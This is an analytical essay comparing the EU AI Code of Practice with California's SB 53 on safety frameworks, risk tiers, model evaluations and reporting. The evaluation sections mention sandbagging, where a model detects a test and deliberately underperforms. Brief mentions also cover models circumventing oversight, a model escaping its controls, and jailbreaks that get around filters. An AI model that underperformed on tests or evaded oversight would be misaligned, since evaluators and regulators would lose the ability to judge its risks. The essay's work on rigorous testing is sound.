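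Unlike the EU Code, SB 53 does not require a company to justify the conclusion that a model's remaining risk is acceptable before releasing it. Suppose a company finds, a week before launch, that its model gives real help with making a pathogen and that its filters catch only some of the dangerous requests. In the EU, it cannot release the model until it can provide that justification. In California, it must review the assessment and the filters in the way its own framework describes. If the framework leaves the final decision to the chief executive, the chief executive can approve the launch. The company is barred from deploying the model only if it wrote a rule against doing so in these circumstances into its framework.

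The Code does not set a maximum level of risk either. For instance, it does not specify the highest tolerable probability of a pandemic. Each signatory writes its own criteria, so a company could try to pass Measure 4.2 by writing criteria so lenient that every model meets them. But Measure 4.1 requires it to justify how its criteria ensure that the risks are acceptable. Whether Measure 4.2 can stop a company from proceeding with a model therefore depends on how closely the AI Office examines that justification.

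### Risk tiers and acceptable risk

A risk tier is a level of capability at which stated safeguards become necessary. Under Measure 4.1, a signatory must define tiers for each systemic risk it has identified. The tiers must be measurable and defined by what the model can do, though the signatory may add other measures, such as the model's tendencies or estimates of risk. At least one tier must be beyond what the model has reached. The framework must also outline the safeguards needed at each tier.

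METR's example framework has two tiers for cyber offence. Testers make a full effort to bring out a model's abilities. The model reaches the first tier if it solves half of the offensive security challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours, and the second if it solves half of those that would take 40 hours. A company whose model reaches the first tier needs safeguards that include identity checks for customers who want advanced cyber capabilities, monitoring for criminal use, and training the model to refuse harmful requests.

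In this example, the 40-hour tier also satisfies the rule that one tier must be beyond the current model's capabilities. When a later model reaches that tier, the company has to define a third one. The rule makes a company plan its safeguards before it needs them.

SB 53 does not require this foresight. The second topic it lists is how the developer defines and assesses thresholds, "which may include multiple-tiered thresholds", so a single threshold is enough. A company whose models passed its only threshold a year ago could still describe that threshold accurately, and readers would learn nothing about what the company plans for more capable models.

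For risks other than the four specified ones, the Code lets a signatory use other acceptance criteria if tiers are unsuitable. This might help with discrimination, for example, where the danger often depends more on who uses a model and how than on how capable the model is. Harmful manipulation is one of the four, so a signatory has to define a measurable tier for it. That tier is probably the hardest of the four to write, because a laboratory test of persuasion is a poor guide to what happens in an election. In its example, METR suggests several safeguards against manipulation but leaves the tier blank.

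Besides defining tiers, the signatory must describe how it uses them to judge each risk, and the overall risk, with a safety margin for error. It must also justify how this method ensures that the risks are acceptable. If its rule is to apply enhanced safeguards at tier 2, for example, the justification would explain why the tier is set at that level and why those safeguards are enough for a model that reaches it.

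A company must also judge its overall risk separately. It may find its cyber risk and its CBRN risk acceptable individually but still have to decide whether it can accept both together. The Code does not prescribe a method, and good examples are scarce. METR's August 2025 version included three, but by November METR had removed two because they "appeared noncompliant". The remaining example is a suggestion from the US standards body NIST to combine the likelihood and impact of each risk.

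### Trigger points, forecasts and outside influence

Three more items are specific to the EU framework. First, the framework must name and justify the trigger points for testing between full assessments. Signatories must run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at suitable points throughout a model's life. These evaluations do not have to meet the strict standards for full evaluations. The trigger points can depend on time, training compute, stage of development, number of users or the tools available to the model, among other things.

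In METR's example, the company tests a model each time its effective compute doubles, after each phase of later training, and before giving it new tools or opening it to new teams. Effective compute is the amount of computing used in training, adjusted for improvements in training methods. If the methods stay the same, a model whose training goes from 10^25 to 10^26 operations would be tested at 2, 4 and 8 times 10^25 as its compute doubles. A signatory would need to explain why a dangerous ability is unlikely to appear and cause harm between one test and the next. METR's example leaves that explanation to the developer.

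A signatory must also forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. For each risk with tiers, it gives a range of dates or a probability distribution, along with its assumptions and uncertainties. It may draw on surveys and on forecasts made with other companies.

Under METR's template, companies give the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of their forecasts. For example, a company might estimate a 10% chance of passing its next cyber tier within four months, a 50% chance within nine and a 90% chance within twenty. If the safeguards for that tier take a year to build, then by its own forecast, the company will probably need them before they are ready. A California framework can leave out such a problem because SB 53 does not require dates.

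Forecasts complicate a joint document because they are commercially sensitive. Competitors can learn something about a company's research from its estimate of when it will reach its next tier. The signatory must show the AI Office its full forecast, but California does not require it to publish the forecast, and it may not want to. The simplest solution is to put the forecasts in an annex for the AI Office.

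Finally, the EU framework must state whether outsiders, including governments, influence decisions to develop, release or use a model, and if so, by what process. This excludes independent external evaluations, because the Code covers them elsewhere. A company that consults a national security agency before each launch would have to describe the consultation process and how much weight it gives the agency's advice.

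For this item, the Code requires a signatory to disclose whether outside bodies have a role in its release decisions, but not to consult any. "No outside body has a role in our release decisions" would be a complete answer. In METR's more demanding example, internal and external teams review the proposed decision and the evidence, then report to the people responsible for risk oversight, who can ask for more testing before they decide.

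### Standards, modified models, incidents and internal use

California also has requirements that an EU framework can leave unmet. A developer must explain how it incorporates standards and industry-consensus best practices into its framework. The EU Code of Practice says only, in a recital, that signatories may be able to rely on international standards. A signatory could therefore follow a NIST guide closely without mentioning it in its EU framework, but would need to name the guide in its California one.

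METR's example has a passage for this purpose. It lists the EU AI Act, the Code, two NIST publications and TIBER-EU, a European framework for testing cyber defences, followed by practices borrowed from Anthropic, OpenAI and research groups. Citing the Code as a standard is convenient because a signatory can then use its European compliance to address this SB 53 requirement. The Code is arguably neither a national nor an international standard, since it is a regional instrument. This matters little if the developer also names other standards, and SB 53 requires only that the developer describe how it approaches incorporating standards.

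The sixth topic includes a test for when a model has changed enough to need new public disclosures. Developers must publish a transparency report for each "substantially modified" version of an existing model, as well as for each new model. SB 53 does not define "substantially modified", so the developer has to define it. A vague test makes it harder to know whether an upgrade needs a new report.

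METR uses the Code's rules on updating Model Reports to decide what counts as a substantial modification. These rules require an update when something has materially undermined the case for accepting the model's risks, such as a change in its abilities, tool access or use. This is a sensible start but too narrow for SB 53, whose transparency report also covers the languages and kinds of output a model supports. If a company adds speech to a text model, it may conclude that the catastrophic risk is unchanged, but its published report will be out of date. A California framework should therefore treat a new kind of output as a possible substantial modification, whatever its effect on risk.

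SB 53 also requires the framework to describe how the developer identifies critical safety incidents and responds to them. METR's example assigns this work to the head of research or product, or a manager that person chooses, and lists responses such as disabling accounts, restricting access to the model and stopping further training. In the EU framework, the signatory must explain who is responsible for managing the response to serious incidents, but most of the Code's rules on incidents are in Commitment 9, which METR does not count as part of the framework's required contents.

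The last topic SB 53 requires is catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents its oversight mechanisms. Under the Code, a signatory must take the models it uses into account, and Measure 4.2 applies to use as well as release, but Measure 1.1 does not require a separate description of internal-use risk. A company whose EU framework mainly covers products will have to add one for SB 53.

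### METR's example framework

METR wrote its example from the point of view of an imaginary developer and put it in the public domain, so any company can copy it. The November 2025 version was the first to address SB 53. It uses colours to separate text by origin:

- text from the specific items in Measure 1.1 or from the AI Act;
- text from the general description that Measure 1.1 requires;
- text from SB 53;
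- text that neither list directly requires, such as sample tests, commitments on reporting and best practices.

Footnotes give the sources of individual passages. For example, the section on risk tiers comes from the Code, and its footnote cites the same requirement in SB 53's second topic.

METR started from a framework written for the EU, which uses the Code's structure. For California, it added a section on internal use and changed the passages on standards, risk selection, model reports, publication and incidents. SB 53's ten topics fit into this structure fairly easily. In some places, one sentence meets both sets of rules. For example, the framework promises a reassessment at least every 12 months, and the footnote cites both the Code's Measure 1.3 and California's section 22757.12(b)(1).

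Besides the manipulation tier and the reasons for the trigger points, the template leaves the company to fill in its forecasts, its security goal and the role of outside actors. Nearly all of these blanks are for EU requirements. METR could write sample answers for most of California's topics because companies can easily borrow a description of an approach, but each developer has to supply its own forecasts and justifications.

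METR warns that its example framework "may not be fully adherent and compliant" and says it does not believe the framework is state-of-the-art or reduces risks to acceptable levels. The example is also not what METR would recommend if there were no regulations to satisfy. METR adds that the safeguards may be insufficient for their tiers and that the tiers do not cover every relevant scenario.

These caveats matter more in the EU than in California. Commitment 1 requires a state-of-the-art framework, and Measure 4.1 requires reasons why the risks are acceptable. If METR is right about its example, a signatory that only filled in the blanks would meet neither requirement. The same document would probably cover all ten topics that California requires.

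Copying the CBRN tier could still cause problems under SB 53, because the tier refers to weapons capable of causing more than 100 deaths, double the law's casualty threshold. It also leaves out radiological weapons, which METR expects to kill relatively few people. But a radiological device that contaminated a city centre could plausibly exceed SB 53's $1 billion threshold for property damage. A developer should lower the death threshold and either include radiological weapons or explain why its models could not contribute to such an attack.

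More seriously, the example includes a promise that a company might be unable to keep. For the second cyber tier, it requires security at RAND's level 4, designed to stop sophisticated state-level attackers, before development begins. Elsewhere it says that security measures at this level and above "have not yet been developed". SB 53 requires large frontier developers to comply with their own frameworks, so a developer that published both passages would be committing itself to wait for security that did not exist when METR wrote them. Waiting may be the right choice, but a company should make that choice deliberately, not by adopting a template.

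### When a framework must change

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If the developer makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer otherwise chooses its own criteria for when to update, and describes them under the sixth topic.

The Code has a fuller procedure. A signatory must assess its framework within 12 months of placing the model on the market and every 12 months after that, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the framework's adequacy or its own adherence to it. Examples include:

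- a material change in how it develops models that could make their risks unacceptable;
- a serious incident or near miss that suggests the risks are not acceptable;
- a material change in a model's risks, for example because a safeguard has become less effective.

An incident involving another company's model can also require a signatory to reassess its framework. For example, if a rival's model escapes its controls, a signatory with a similar model may have to reassess straight away. SB 53 imposes no such duty, although a developer could write one into its California framework.

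Under the Code, a signatory assesses whether its processes suit its models as it builds and uses them now, and as it expects to over the next 12 months. It also records each time it failed to follow the framework and why, and if it may fail again, it makes a plan to address that risk. SB 53 does not specify what a yearly review must contain, so a review that meets the Code's rules will also meet California's. A company can do one review for both if it does so by the earlier of the two dates.

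The two regimes require slightly different records of changes to the framework. Under the EU Code, each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. SB 53 requires a justification, but only for material modifications. The changelog can include this justification, but an entry such as "we raised the threshold to reflect new evidence" gives a reason without showing that the change is sound. The company should also explain what the evidence was and why the higher threshold is still safe.

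### One change, two deadlines

Under the EU Code, a signatory must give the AI Office access to its unredacted framework within five business days of confirming any update, however small. The Code defines "confirmed" as having received the approvals that the signatory's own governance rules require.

For example, a company might tighten its cyber tiers, which is a material change, and get final approval from its board committee on Monday 1 March 2027. It must give the AI Office access to the modified framework within five business days of the approval, by Monday 8 March. It must also publish the modified framework on its website, with a justification, within 30 days, by Wednesday 31 March. The published version may contain redactions that SB 53 allows. If there is nothing to redact, the company could meet both deadlines by publishing the whole framework by 8 March and sending the AI Office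 the link.

A signatory must have confirmed its framework at least two weeks before it places a model on the market, and no more than four weeks after it notifies the Commission under Article 52(1) that the model has met the conditions for systemic risk. The safer reading is that the two-week rule also applies to an update that a new model depends on. On that reading, the company cannot launch the model before 15 March, and Californians could then use it for up to 16 days before the company has to publish the new tiers.

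SB 53 is less precise about when its period begins. The period runs from when the developer "makes" a material modification, which could mean the day the change is approved or the day it takes effect. If the committee approved the change on 1 March but delayed its effect until 1 April, a lawyer could argue for a deadline of 1 May. The company would gain little from relying on this argument, because by then the AI Office would have had the new framework for over seven weeks while the public was still reading the old one.

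## How model evaluations must be done

A signatory has to measure what a model can do before it can compare the model with the risk tiers in its framework. The Code sets detailed rules for this measurement, including how many working days testers should have. SB 53 assumes that a large frontier developer will assess its models for dangerous capabilities, but the developer chooses the tests, the testers and how much effort the testers put in.

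### From outside information to a risk estimate

Commitment 3 of the Code (Samwald et al.) splits the analysis of each systemic risk into five parts, covered by Measures 3.1 to 3.5. The parts may overlap, and a signatory may have to return to an earlier one when later results change its view of the risk.

Under Measure 3.1, the signatory gathers information that is not tied to a specific model. For biological weapons, it might interview virologists, look up what competing models can already do, study past incidents and check training data for signs of tampering. For harmful manipulation, it might also survey ordinary users, since the Code's suggested methods include community consultations. The findings must inform the tests' design, so the signatory has to gather this information before testing.

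Measure 3.2 requires model evaluations that are at least state-of-the-art. They must cover the kinds of input and output that matter for the risk. For example, if a model can interpret photographs of laboratory equipment, a biology evaluation made up only of written questions is probably incomplete. The Code does not prescribe a particular test, but its examples include:

- question-and-answer sets and benchmarks;
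- red-teaming, in which testers attack the model to make it misbehave;
- human uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with and without the model;
- model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a harmful trait so that they can study it;
- proxy evaluations, which stand in for tests on classified material.

Some testing must be open-ended, to find unexpected behaviour and the limits of the model's abilities. A benchmark measures only what its designers thought to test. For example, a biologist who spends a week working with the model might discover that it is mediocre at textbook questions but very good at working out why an experiment failed.

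Measure 3.3 covers risk modelling, in which the signatory traces the paths that could lead to harm. A path to a pandemic might run from choosing a pathogen to obtaining it, growing it and releasing it. A model that helps a lot with choosing the pathogen but hardly at all with growing it may change the overall risk very little, because the attacker still gets stuck at the growing step.

Under Measure 3.4, the signatory then estimates the probability and severity of the harm, in numbers or words. The Code's examples are a rating such as "moderate", a matrix entry for an unlikely event with a high impact, and a percentage range combined with a range of damage in euros. Words are easier to defend when data are scarce, but one company could use "unlikely" to mean 1% and another could use it to mean 20%. SB 53 does not require a developer to estimate probability or severity.

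Under Measure 3.5, signatories continue the analysis after release by monitoring how people use the model and what it turns out to be able to do. They can use methods such as bug bounties, incident reporting forms, and searches of public forums and known malware. A company that builds its own products on the model must also monitor it in those products. The results can show that a risk the company accepted at launch is no longer acceptable.

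### Rigour and elicitation

Appendix 3 of the Code sets the quality standard for the evaluations in a full risk assessment. The first requirement is scientific rigour, which has three elements.

Internal validity means the result is accurate within the test. A signatory can show it by using enough questions, keeping the answers out of the training data, repeating the test under different conditions and reading the transcripts. External validity means the result is a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test, so testers should document how the test differs from real use. Reproducibility means other researchers can obtain consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

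Reproducibility is hard to show for weapons tests, because publishing the questions could help an attacker and put the answers into the next model's training data. The Code allows for this by suggesting secure release of the data and code to the AI Office as one way to show reproducibility.

The second requirement is elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full capability. A weak result may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. They can improve the prompts, give the model more computing time for each answer, connect it to tools, or build scaffolding, software that lets it plan its work and retry failed steps. They can also fine-tune it by training it further on the task.

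Appendix 3.2 sets two minimum levels of effort. First, testers must be as able to elicit the model's capabilities as the people who might misuse it in the company's own risk scenarios. If one scenario involves a well-funded group that fine-tunes a stolen model, the testers must fine-tune the model too. Second, they must test the model under the conditions in which it is expected to be used. A company that plans to sell its model with software for designing DNA sequences must test the two together. The company must also consider how customers use similar models, if it knows about those uses and cannot rule them out for its own model.

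Testers must also minimise the risk that the model deceives them. Sandbagging, in which a model detects a test and deliberately underperforms, would make a dangerous model look safe. More computing time does not solve this problem. The Code's definition of internal validity refers to techniques that measure or reduce a model's ability to evade oversight, but signatories choose which techniques to use.

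### Testing the safeguards

The more a signatory relies on its safeguards to justify accepting a risk, the more thoroughly it must test them. Suppose one company argues that its model is too weak to help with a pathogen, while another admits that its model could help but argues that a filter blocks the answers. The second company must test its filter much more thoroughly, because the filter is the main thing preventing users from getting dangerous answers.

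The company must test the filter against people who try to defeat it, for example by jailbreaking, which means writing prompts that get around a model's restrictions. Appendix 3.3 also requires the company to consider whether anybody has already got around its safeguards, and how likely the safeguards are to become less effective, as they may when people find new jailbreaks.

### Staff, access, time and computing power

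A signatory's evaluation teams must have both technical skill and knowledge of the risk they are evaluating. The Code lists these indications of expertise: a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, a published and recognised evaluation method, and three years' work in the field. Even a skilled team of machine-learning engineers would therefore struggle to qualify for a biology evaluation without a biologist.

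Samwald and colleagues also specify what a team needs from the company:

- **Access.** Where appropriate, the team should be able to see the model's internal signals, its raw output scores and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering). It also needs the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" version that developers have not trained to refuse.
- **Information.** This includes the system prompt, past test results and relevant training data, as appropriate for the risk.
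- **Time.** At least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods.
- **Computing power and engineers.** The team needs enough computing power for long runs and repeats, and engineers who can fix software bugs and refusals that make the model look less capable.

The 20 days are an example, not a fixed minimum, but a signatory that gave its team only a week would need a good explanation. The access requirement also creates a risk, because more people can reach a version of the model without its usual protections. The signatory therefore has to secure the evaluations.

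### When a signatory needs outside evaluators

In addition to its own tests, a signatory must have independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk. These evaluators need significant expertise in the risk, experience in model evaluation and adequate information security. A laboratory that understands pathogens may know little about election propaganda, so one model may need several outside teams.

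A signatory can do without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model for that risk. The second is when the signatory starts looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and still cannot appoint anyone qualified. In the second case, it must count the missing evaluation as an additional source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

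"Independent" means free from financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory, and free from its control in reaching conclusions. The Code does not specify whether an evaluator's fee counts as financial dependence. An ordinary fee presumably does not, since few qualified evaluators would work unpaid, but the independence of a small firm that earns most of its income from the signatory would be doubtful.

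Under Measure 3.5, the signatory must still give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access after release. This access covers the version on the market that is most capable with respect to the risk in question, its chain of thought if available, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. The signatory must publish its criteria for choosing among applicants and may not train its models on the evaluators' inputs or outputs without their express permission.

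The signatory also may not retaliate against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing their findings, provided they follow certain rules, such as not deliberately endangering public safety. It can ask them to follow its disclosure policy, but that policy can delay publication by at most 30 business days (about six weeks) unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models

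This exemption is for models that add little to a risk the signatory already understands. A typical candidate would be a smaller, cheaper version of a model that has already been fully assessed.

The signatory first needs a safe reference model. The model must either have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 or have completed the full process, with its risks found acceptable and its Model Report received by the AI Office. The signatory must also know enough about the model, which the Code assumes if the signatory developed it. Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

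The new model then has to meet three conditions for the risk in question:

1. The signatory does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant, up-to-date lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The signatory may disregard a small gain that does not materially increase the risk.
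3. No known difference between the two models, such as weaker safeguards or access to new tools, could foreseeably lead to a material increase in the risk.

The signatory must apply a wide enough safety margin to its comparison. It also makes a separate comparison for each risk, so a new model that is better at programming might need outside testing for cyber offence but not for biology.

A model from before July 2025 can serve as a reference even if nobody assessed it under the Code. This is of little use to a company releasing a new flagship, because the flagship will normally beat its predecessors on the benchmarks. If a reference model later loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or complete the work it had skipped.

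The exemption mainly removes the duties to get an outside evaluation before release and to give evaluators free access afterwards. The company still has to identify the risks and run the benchmarks that support its claim.

### What SB 53 requires

In AGORA's copy of SB 53, the item on mitigations refers to the "results of assessments undertaken", so a large frontier developer could hardly comply without assessing its models. But the statute sets no rules on sample sizes, elicitation, safety margins, the qualifications of testers or the time they need.

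SB 53 sets no rules for outside evaluators. A developer only has to follow what its own framework says about them. If the framework says the developer will commission an external biology evaluation before each major release, it must do so, but if the framework only promises to "consider" one, the developer can decide against it every time, as long as it has considered it.

Under SB 53, giving a third party access to a model mainly to evaluate it does not count as deployment, so a developer can bring in outside testers before launch without first publishing a transparency report.

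Legislators considered a stricter version of SB 53 that, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, would have required annual third-party audits of developers' compliance with their own safety protocols. The requirement would have started in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow, but the enacted statute does not include it.

### What SB 813 and AB 1405 change

Governor Newsom signed two further bills on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. Neither requires a developer to have its models tested or audited.

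SB 813 creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must write the application requirements and criteria, and procedures for suspending or ending a designation. The new chapter does not require any developer to engage one of these organizations or undergo an audit as a condition of operating in California, according to the chaptered text on GovBuddy's bill-tracking page, *SB 813* (2026). The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

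SB 813 defines independence much as the Code does. Both definitions exclude operational or management dependence on the company, require freedom from its control in reaching conclusions, and mention contractual safeguards and conflict-of-interest policies. The California drafters seem to have borrowed the Code's wording but left out its reference to financial dependence. A separate provision lets a verification organisation accept payment at reasonable market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result.

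AB 1405 regulates the auditors. According to *AB 1405* (2026), an entry in CalMatters' database of bills, the agency must set up a public registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Auditors generally may not review their own work or assign someone to an audit if the company employed that person on the same subject in the previous 12 months. Their reports must describe what they could not assess and any material gaps in their access.

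A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a developer needs to comply with state law. A review of whether a company followed its California framework would clearly qualify, because SB 53 requires the company to follow it. A test that measures only the model's biology knowledge probably would not qualify, since it does not examine the company's controls. An outside test of a filter that the company promises in its framework is harder to classify, and the agency may have to settle it by regulation.

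The two acts could still affect SB 53 indirectly. The agency must convene working groups to help identify standards, and a developer must already explain how it incorporates industry-consensus best practices into its framework. If the working groups agree on a good way to test models, a developer that ignores it will find that explanation harder to write. A court may also treat an audit that follows an identified standard as relevant, though not conclusive, in a case about harm from an AI system. But for now, a developer that promises no outside evaluation under SB 53 does not have to arrange one.

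### A hypothetical biology test

Suppose a company has signed the Code and is a large frontier developer under SB 53. It gives its new model 400 questions on planning and troubleshooting laboratory work with dangerous pathogens. The model answers 224 correctly, or 56%. Human experts average 50%. The company's risk tier begins at 60%, or 240 correct answers, so the model seems to fall 16 correct answers short.

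Whether the model has reached the tier does not depend on the expert average. But a company whose model already outscores experts will need good reasons for setting the tier above expert level when it argues that the risk is acceptable.

The Code requires several more steps before the company can conclude that the model is below the tier. First, the testers should check whether the model refused any questions. If it refused 30 of the 400, its 224 correct answers came from the other 370, a success rate of 60.5%. At that rate, it would also have answered about 18 of the refused questions correctly, for a total of 242, which is above the tier. The testers therefore need to test a version of the model that does not refuse.

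Suppose they do so, and that version also scores 56%. The score could still be low by chance. If the questions are a random sample of those the company could have asked, the 95% confidence interval for a score of 56% on 400 questions runs from about 51% to 61%, so the model's true score could be above the 60% tier. With the same score, the company would need roughly 600 questions to bring the top of the interval below 60%.

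The testers must also try harder to elicit the model's abilities. If an attacker could give the model a search engine and fine-tune it on biology papers, the testers must do the same, rather than allowing it only one attempt per question and no tools. They should look for signs that the model recognised the test and held back. They also need to test the model in open-ended ways and have some evidence that the questions reflect laboratory work.

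Even then, Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin. The margin must account for possible under-elicitation, the accuracy of similar assessments in the past, and improvements in the model's capabilities after the test. The Code sets no figure, so the company has to justify its own. Suppose that users of its previous model later found prompts and tools that raised that model's score on this test by seven points. A seven-point margin would take the new model to 63%, and the company should treat the tier as reached. With a three-point margin, the new model would be at 59% and the company could conclude that the tier had not been reached, but it would have to explain why it expects the test to underestimate this model by less.

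Unless an exception applies, the company also needs independent evaluators to test the model for biological risk. If its best reference model scored 48% and the new model scored 56%, the company can hardly use these results to claim that the new model is similarly safe. A public call for evaluators that lasts 20 business days, followed by a 20-business-day evaluation, takes eight weeks, not counting time to agree contracts. A company that starts looking for evaluators when it gets the 56% result will probably have to postpone a launch planned for the following month.

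The company could instead assume that the model has reached the tier and apply the safeguards for that tier. It would no longer need to argue over four percentage points, but it would depend heavily on the safeguards and have to test them thoroughly. Either way, it must still model the risk, estimate its probability and severity, and decide whether the risk is acceptable.

SB 53 requires much less than the Code of Practice. If a company's SB 53 framework sets the threshold at "a score of 60% on our biology test" and describes the test as a single run by the company's own staff, the company can record 56% and conclude that the model is below the threshold. It must review the assessment before deployment, in whatever way its framework describes, and publish a summary. It does not have to correct for refusals, add questions, apply a margin or hire anyone.

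If the company's framework promised more, such as a seven-point margin, the company would have to keep that promise in California too. California also bans false or misleading statements. If staff had already obtained 63% with better prompts, and the company published 56% as the most the model could do, the statement could well be materially misleading. The company would have a defence if it reasonably and in good faith believed 56% was accurate, so it matters what the testers tried and who knew the results.

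### The dispute over method

In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) calls the statute a good first step on transparency but argues that Congress should not copy it. ARI objects that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify companies' claims. Enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, so it may reach only the more egregious cases. ARI also objects that the law sets no minimum standard, so a company could admit to doing "essentially nothing" about frontier AI risks.

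The second claim is slightly overstated, since a framework has to consist of documented protocols. But the biology example suggests that those protocols could contain very little. A single test, run by the company's own staff, might satisfy SB 53 and still fail to show that a model is well above the tier.

The Carnegie report by Ziosi and others, published about a year after ARI's paper, defends California's approach. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench ineffective policies if they act too early and leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 therefore lets companies choose their practices but requires them to disclose evidence that can inform later laws. The argument is persuasive for individual tests. If the legislature had written a particular biology quiz into SB 53, companies might have to keep using it long after every new model could pass.

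ARI's proposals already answer this argument. ARI wants expert agencies to set standards, drawing on the best practices that companies develop, and to have the power to update the rules. It also cites the version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed, which required "reasonable" safety protocols without listing tests. Outside verification also leaves companies free to change their methods, because an auditor can check whichever test the company used.

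The Carnegie report largely concedes the critics' point about verification. It argues that SB 53 already empowers public bodies to check companies' claims, but it also says that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and that the statute should not be the final step. The report could add that an audit duty is of little use without competent auditors, which was the reason for the 2030 start date in the earlier bill. Critics could reply that a firm duty with a future date would give auditors a reason to enter the market, while SB 813 offers them a state designation without guaranteeing any customers.

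Both sides rely on the earlier California Report on Frontier AI Policy. Carnegie traces "trust but verify" to it, and ARI quotes its statement that "Transparency alone is insufficient". Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California report, also contributed to the Carnegie report and has since joined Anthropic. Other contributors have moved to OpenAI and to OES, which implements part of SB 53. These moves are relevant context, but they do not make the contributors' argument wrong.

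The Code sets standards for testing without requiring a particular test, which weakens the case for having no rules on method. A duty to match the effort of a likely attacker still applies when the attacker's tools improve. CSET suggested in July 2025 that the Code's chapter could serve as a minimum standard of practice and shape expectations for frontier AI well beyond Europe. Ziosi was a vice-chair of one of the working groups that drafted the Code, so supporting California's flexibility evidently does not mean opposing European rules on testing.

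California's approach also falls short on its own terms if the purpose of SB 53 is to gather evidence, because legislators need results they can compare. A score of 56% after two months of determined elicitation is a very different finding from the same score after an afternoon's testing, and SB 53 requires neither amount of effort. The defenders' best answer is that the Code's standards are themselves vague. A signatory can spend months on its evaluations and still not know whether the AI Office will consider a three-point margin wide enough.

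## What is reported about each model, and who sees it

After testing a model, a developer has to report on it to the AI Office in a confidential Model Report and to the public in the transparency report that SB 53 requires. A California Assembly committee called SB 53 "a very light-touch approach", which describes the transparency report well. Anyone can read that report, but it may contain only a few sentences about risk.

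| | Model Report (the Code) | Transparency report (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Every signatory with a model covered by Article 55 | Every frontier developer |
| Content | Reasons for accepting the risks, all relevant test results, methods, samples, safeguards and plans | Seven basic facts, plus four summaries from large developers |
| First due | When the model goes on the EU market, with a possible delay for most of the contents | Before or at the same time as deployment |
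| Updates | When the case for accepting the risks weakens, and every six months for the most capable models | With each new or substantially modified model |
| Reader | AI Office | Anyone |
| Permitted redactions | Only those that national security law requires | Five grounds, including trade secrets and public safety |

### Seven facts and four summaries

In AGORA's copy of SB 53, section 22757.12(c)(1) requires every frontier developer, large or small, to publish:

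1. its website;
2. a way for a person to contact it;
3. the model's release date;
4. the languages the model supports;
5. the kinds of output it supports, such as text or images;
6. its intended uses;
7. any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on its use.

None of these facts concerns catastrophic risk. A small company could list them all on half a page without disclosing whether it had tested the model for anything.

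A large frontier developer must also summarise the catastrophic risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results, how far third-party evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took to follow the framework for that model. All four depend on what the developer committed to in its framework, so a developer that made few commitments has little to summarise.

The company in the biology example, whose model scored 56% against a threshold of 60%, might write: "We tested whether the model could help with dangerous laboratory work. It scored below our threshold. No outside evaluators took part. We reviewed the result before launch, as our framework requires." These sentences arguably cover all four items. The company would not have to publish the score, the number of questions or how many the model refused to answer. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to match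 or exceed industry best practice in these disclosures.

### What goes into a Model Report

Measures 7.1 to 7.5 of the Code set out the contents of the detailed Model Report that signatories must give the AI Office. The signatory first describes the model's architecture, capabilities and tendencies, how it trained the model and on what data, and how the model differs from its others. It explains how people use the model and how it expects them to use it, including any use in building, supervising or testing other models. It also specifies how it intends the model to behave: which principles the model should follow, which instructions take priority, which topics it should refuse, and the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user writes anything).

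Measure 7.2 then requires the signatory to justify going ahead by explaining in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable, including its safety margins. The signatory must also describe how it made the decision and whether outsiders influenced it, and list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. If the justification relies on a filter, for example, one condition might be that users find a reliable way round it.

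Measure 7.3 of the EU Code of Practice requires signatories to report all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and to describe the tasks, the scoring and the effort testers made to bring out the model's abilities. Signatories must also compare the scores across model versions and test settings and, where applicable, with human baselines. They must describe the access and resources their testers had. Because the measure covers all relevant results, if the company's staff had obtained 63% on the biology test with better prompts, the company would have to report that result alongside the 56%.

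The signatory must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection stops a company from choosing flattering examples, but five samples can easily miss a problem. If the model refused 30 of 400 questions, five random samples would include a refusal only about a third of the time, while forty would include one about 96% of the time. The AI Office can ask for a sufficiently large number of further samples, and would need to do so to detect a problem of this size reliably. The signatory must also provide any record of a test run that materially informs the understanding of a risk, even if it was not among the random samples.

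The signatory describes each safeguard and its limitations. It also compares the risks when safeguards are in place to the risks from a fully elicited model, so the AI Office can see how much the company is relying on the safeguards. It names the kinds of attacker it means to keep out, lists its security protections and justifies any departure from the measures in the Code's appendix.

The most commercially sensitive item is probably the plan for the next six months. The signatory must give a high-level description of the techniques and assets it intends to use to develop the model further, including other AI models. It must also explain how future models may differ in capabilities and tendencies, and what new safeguards it intends to add. Under the recitals, the AI Office will understand that these plans may change, so a company that later changes them has not misreported them.

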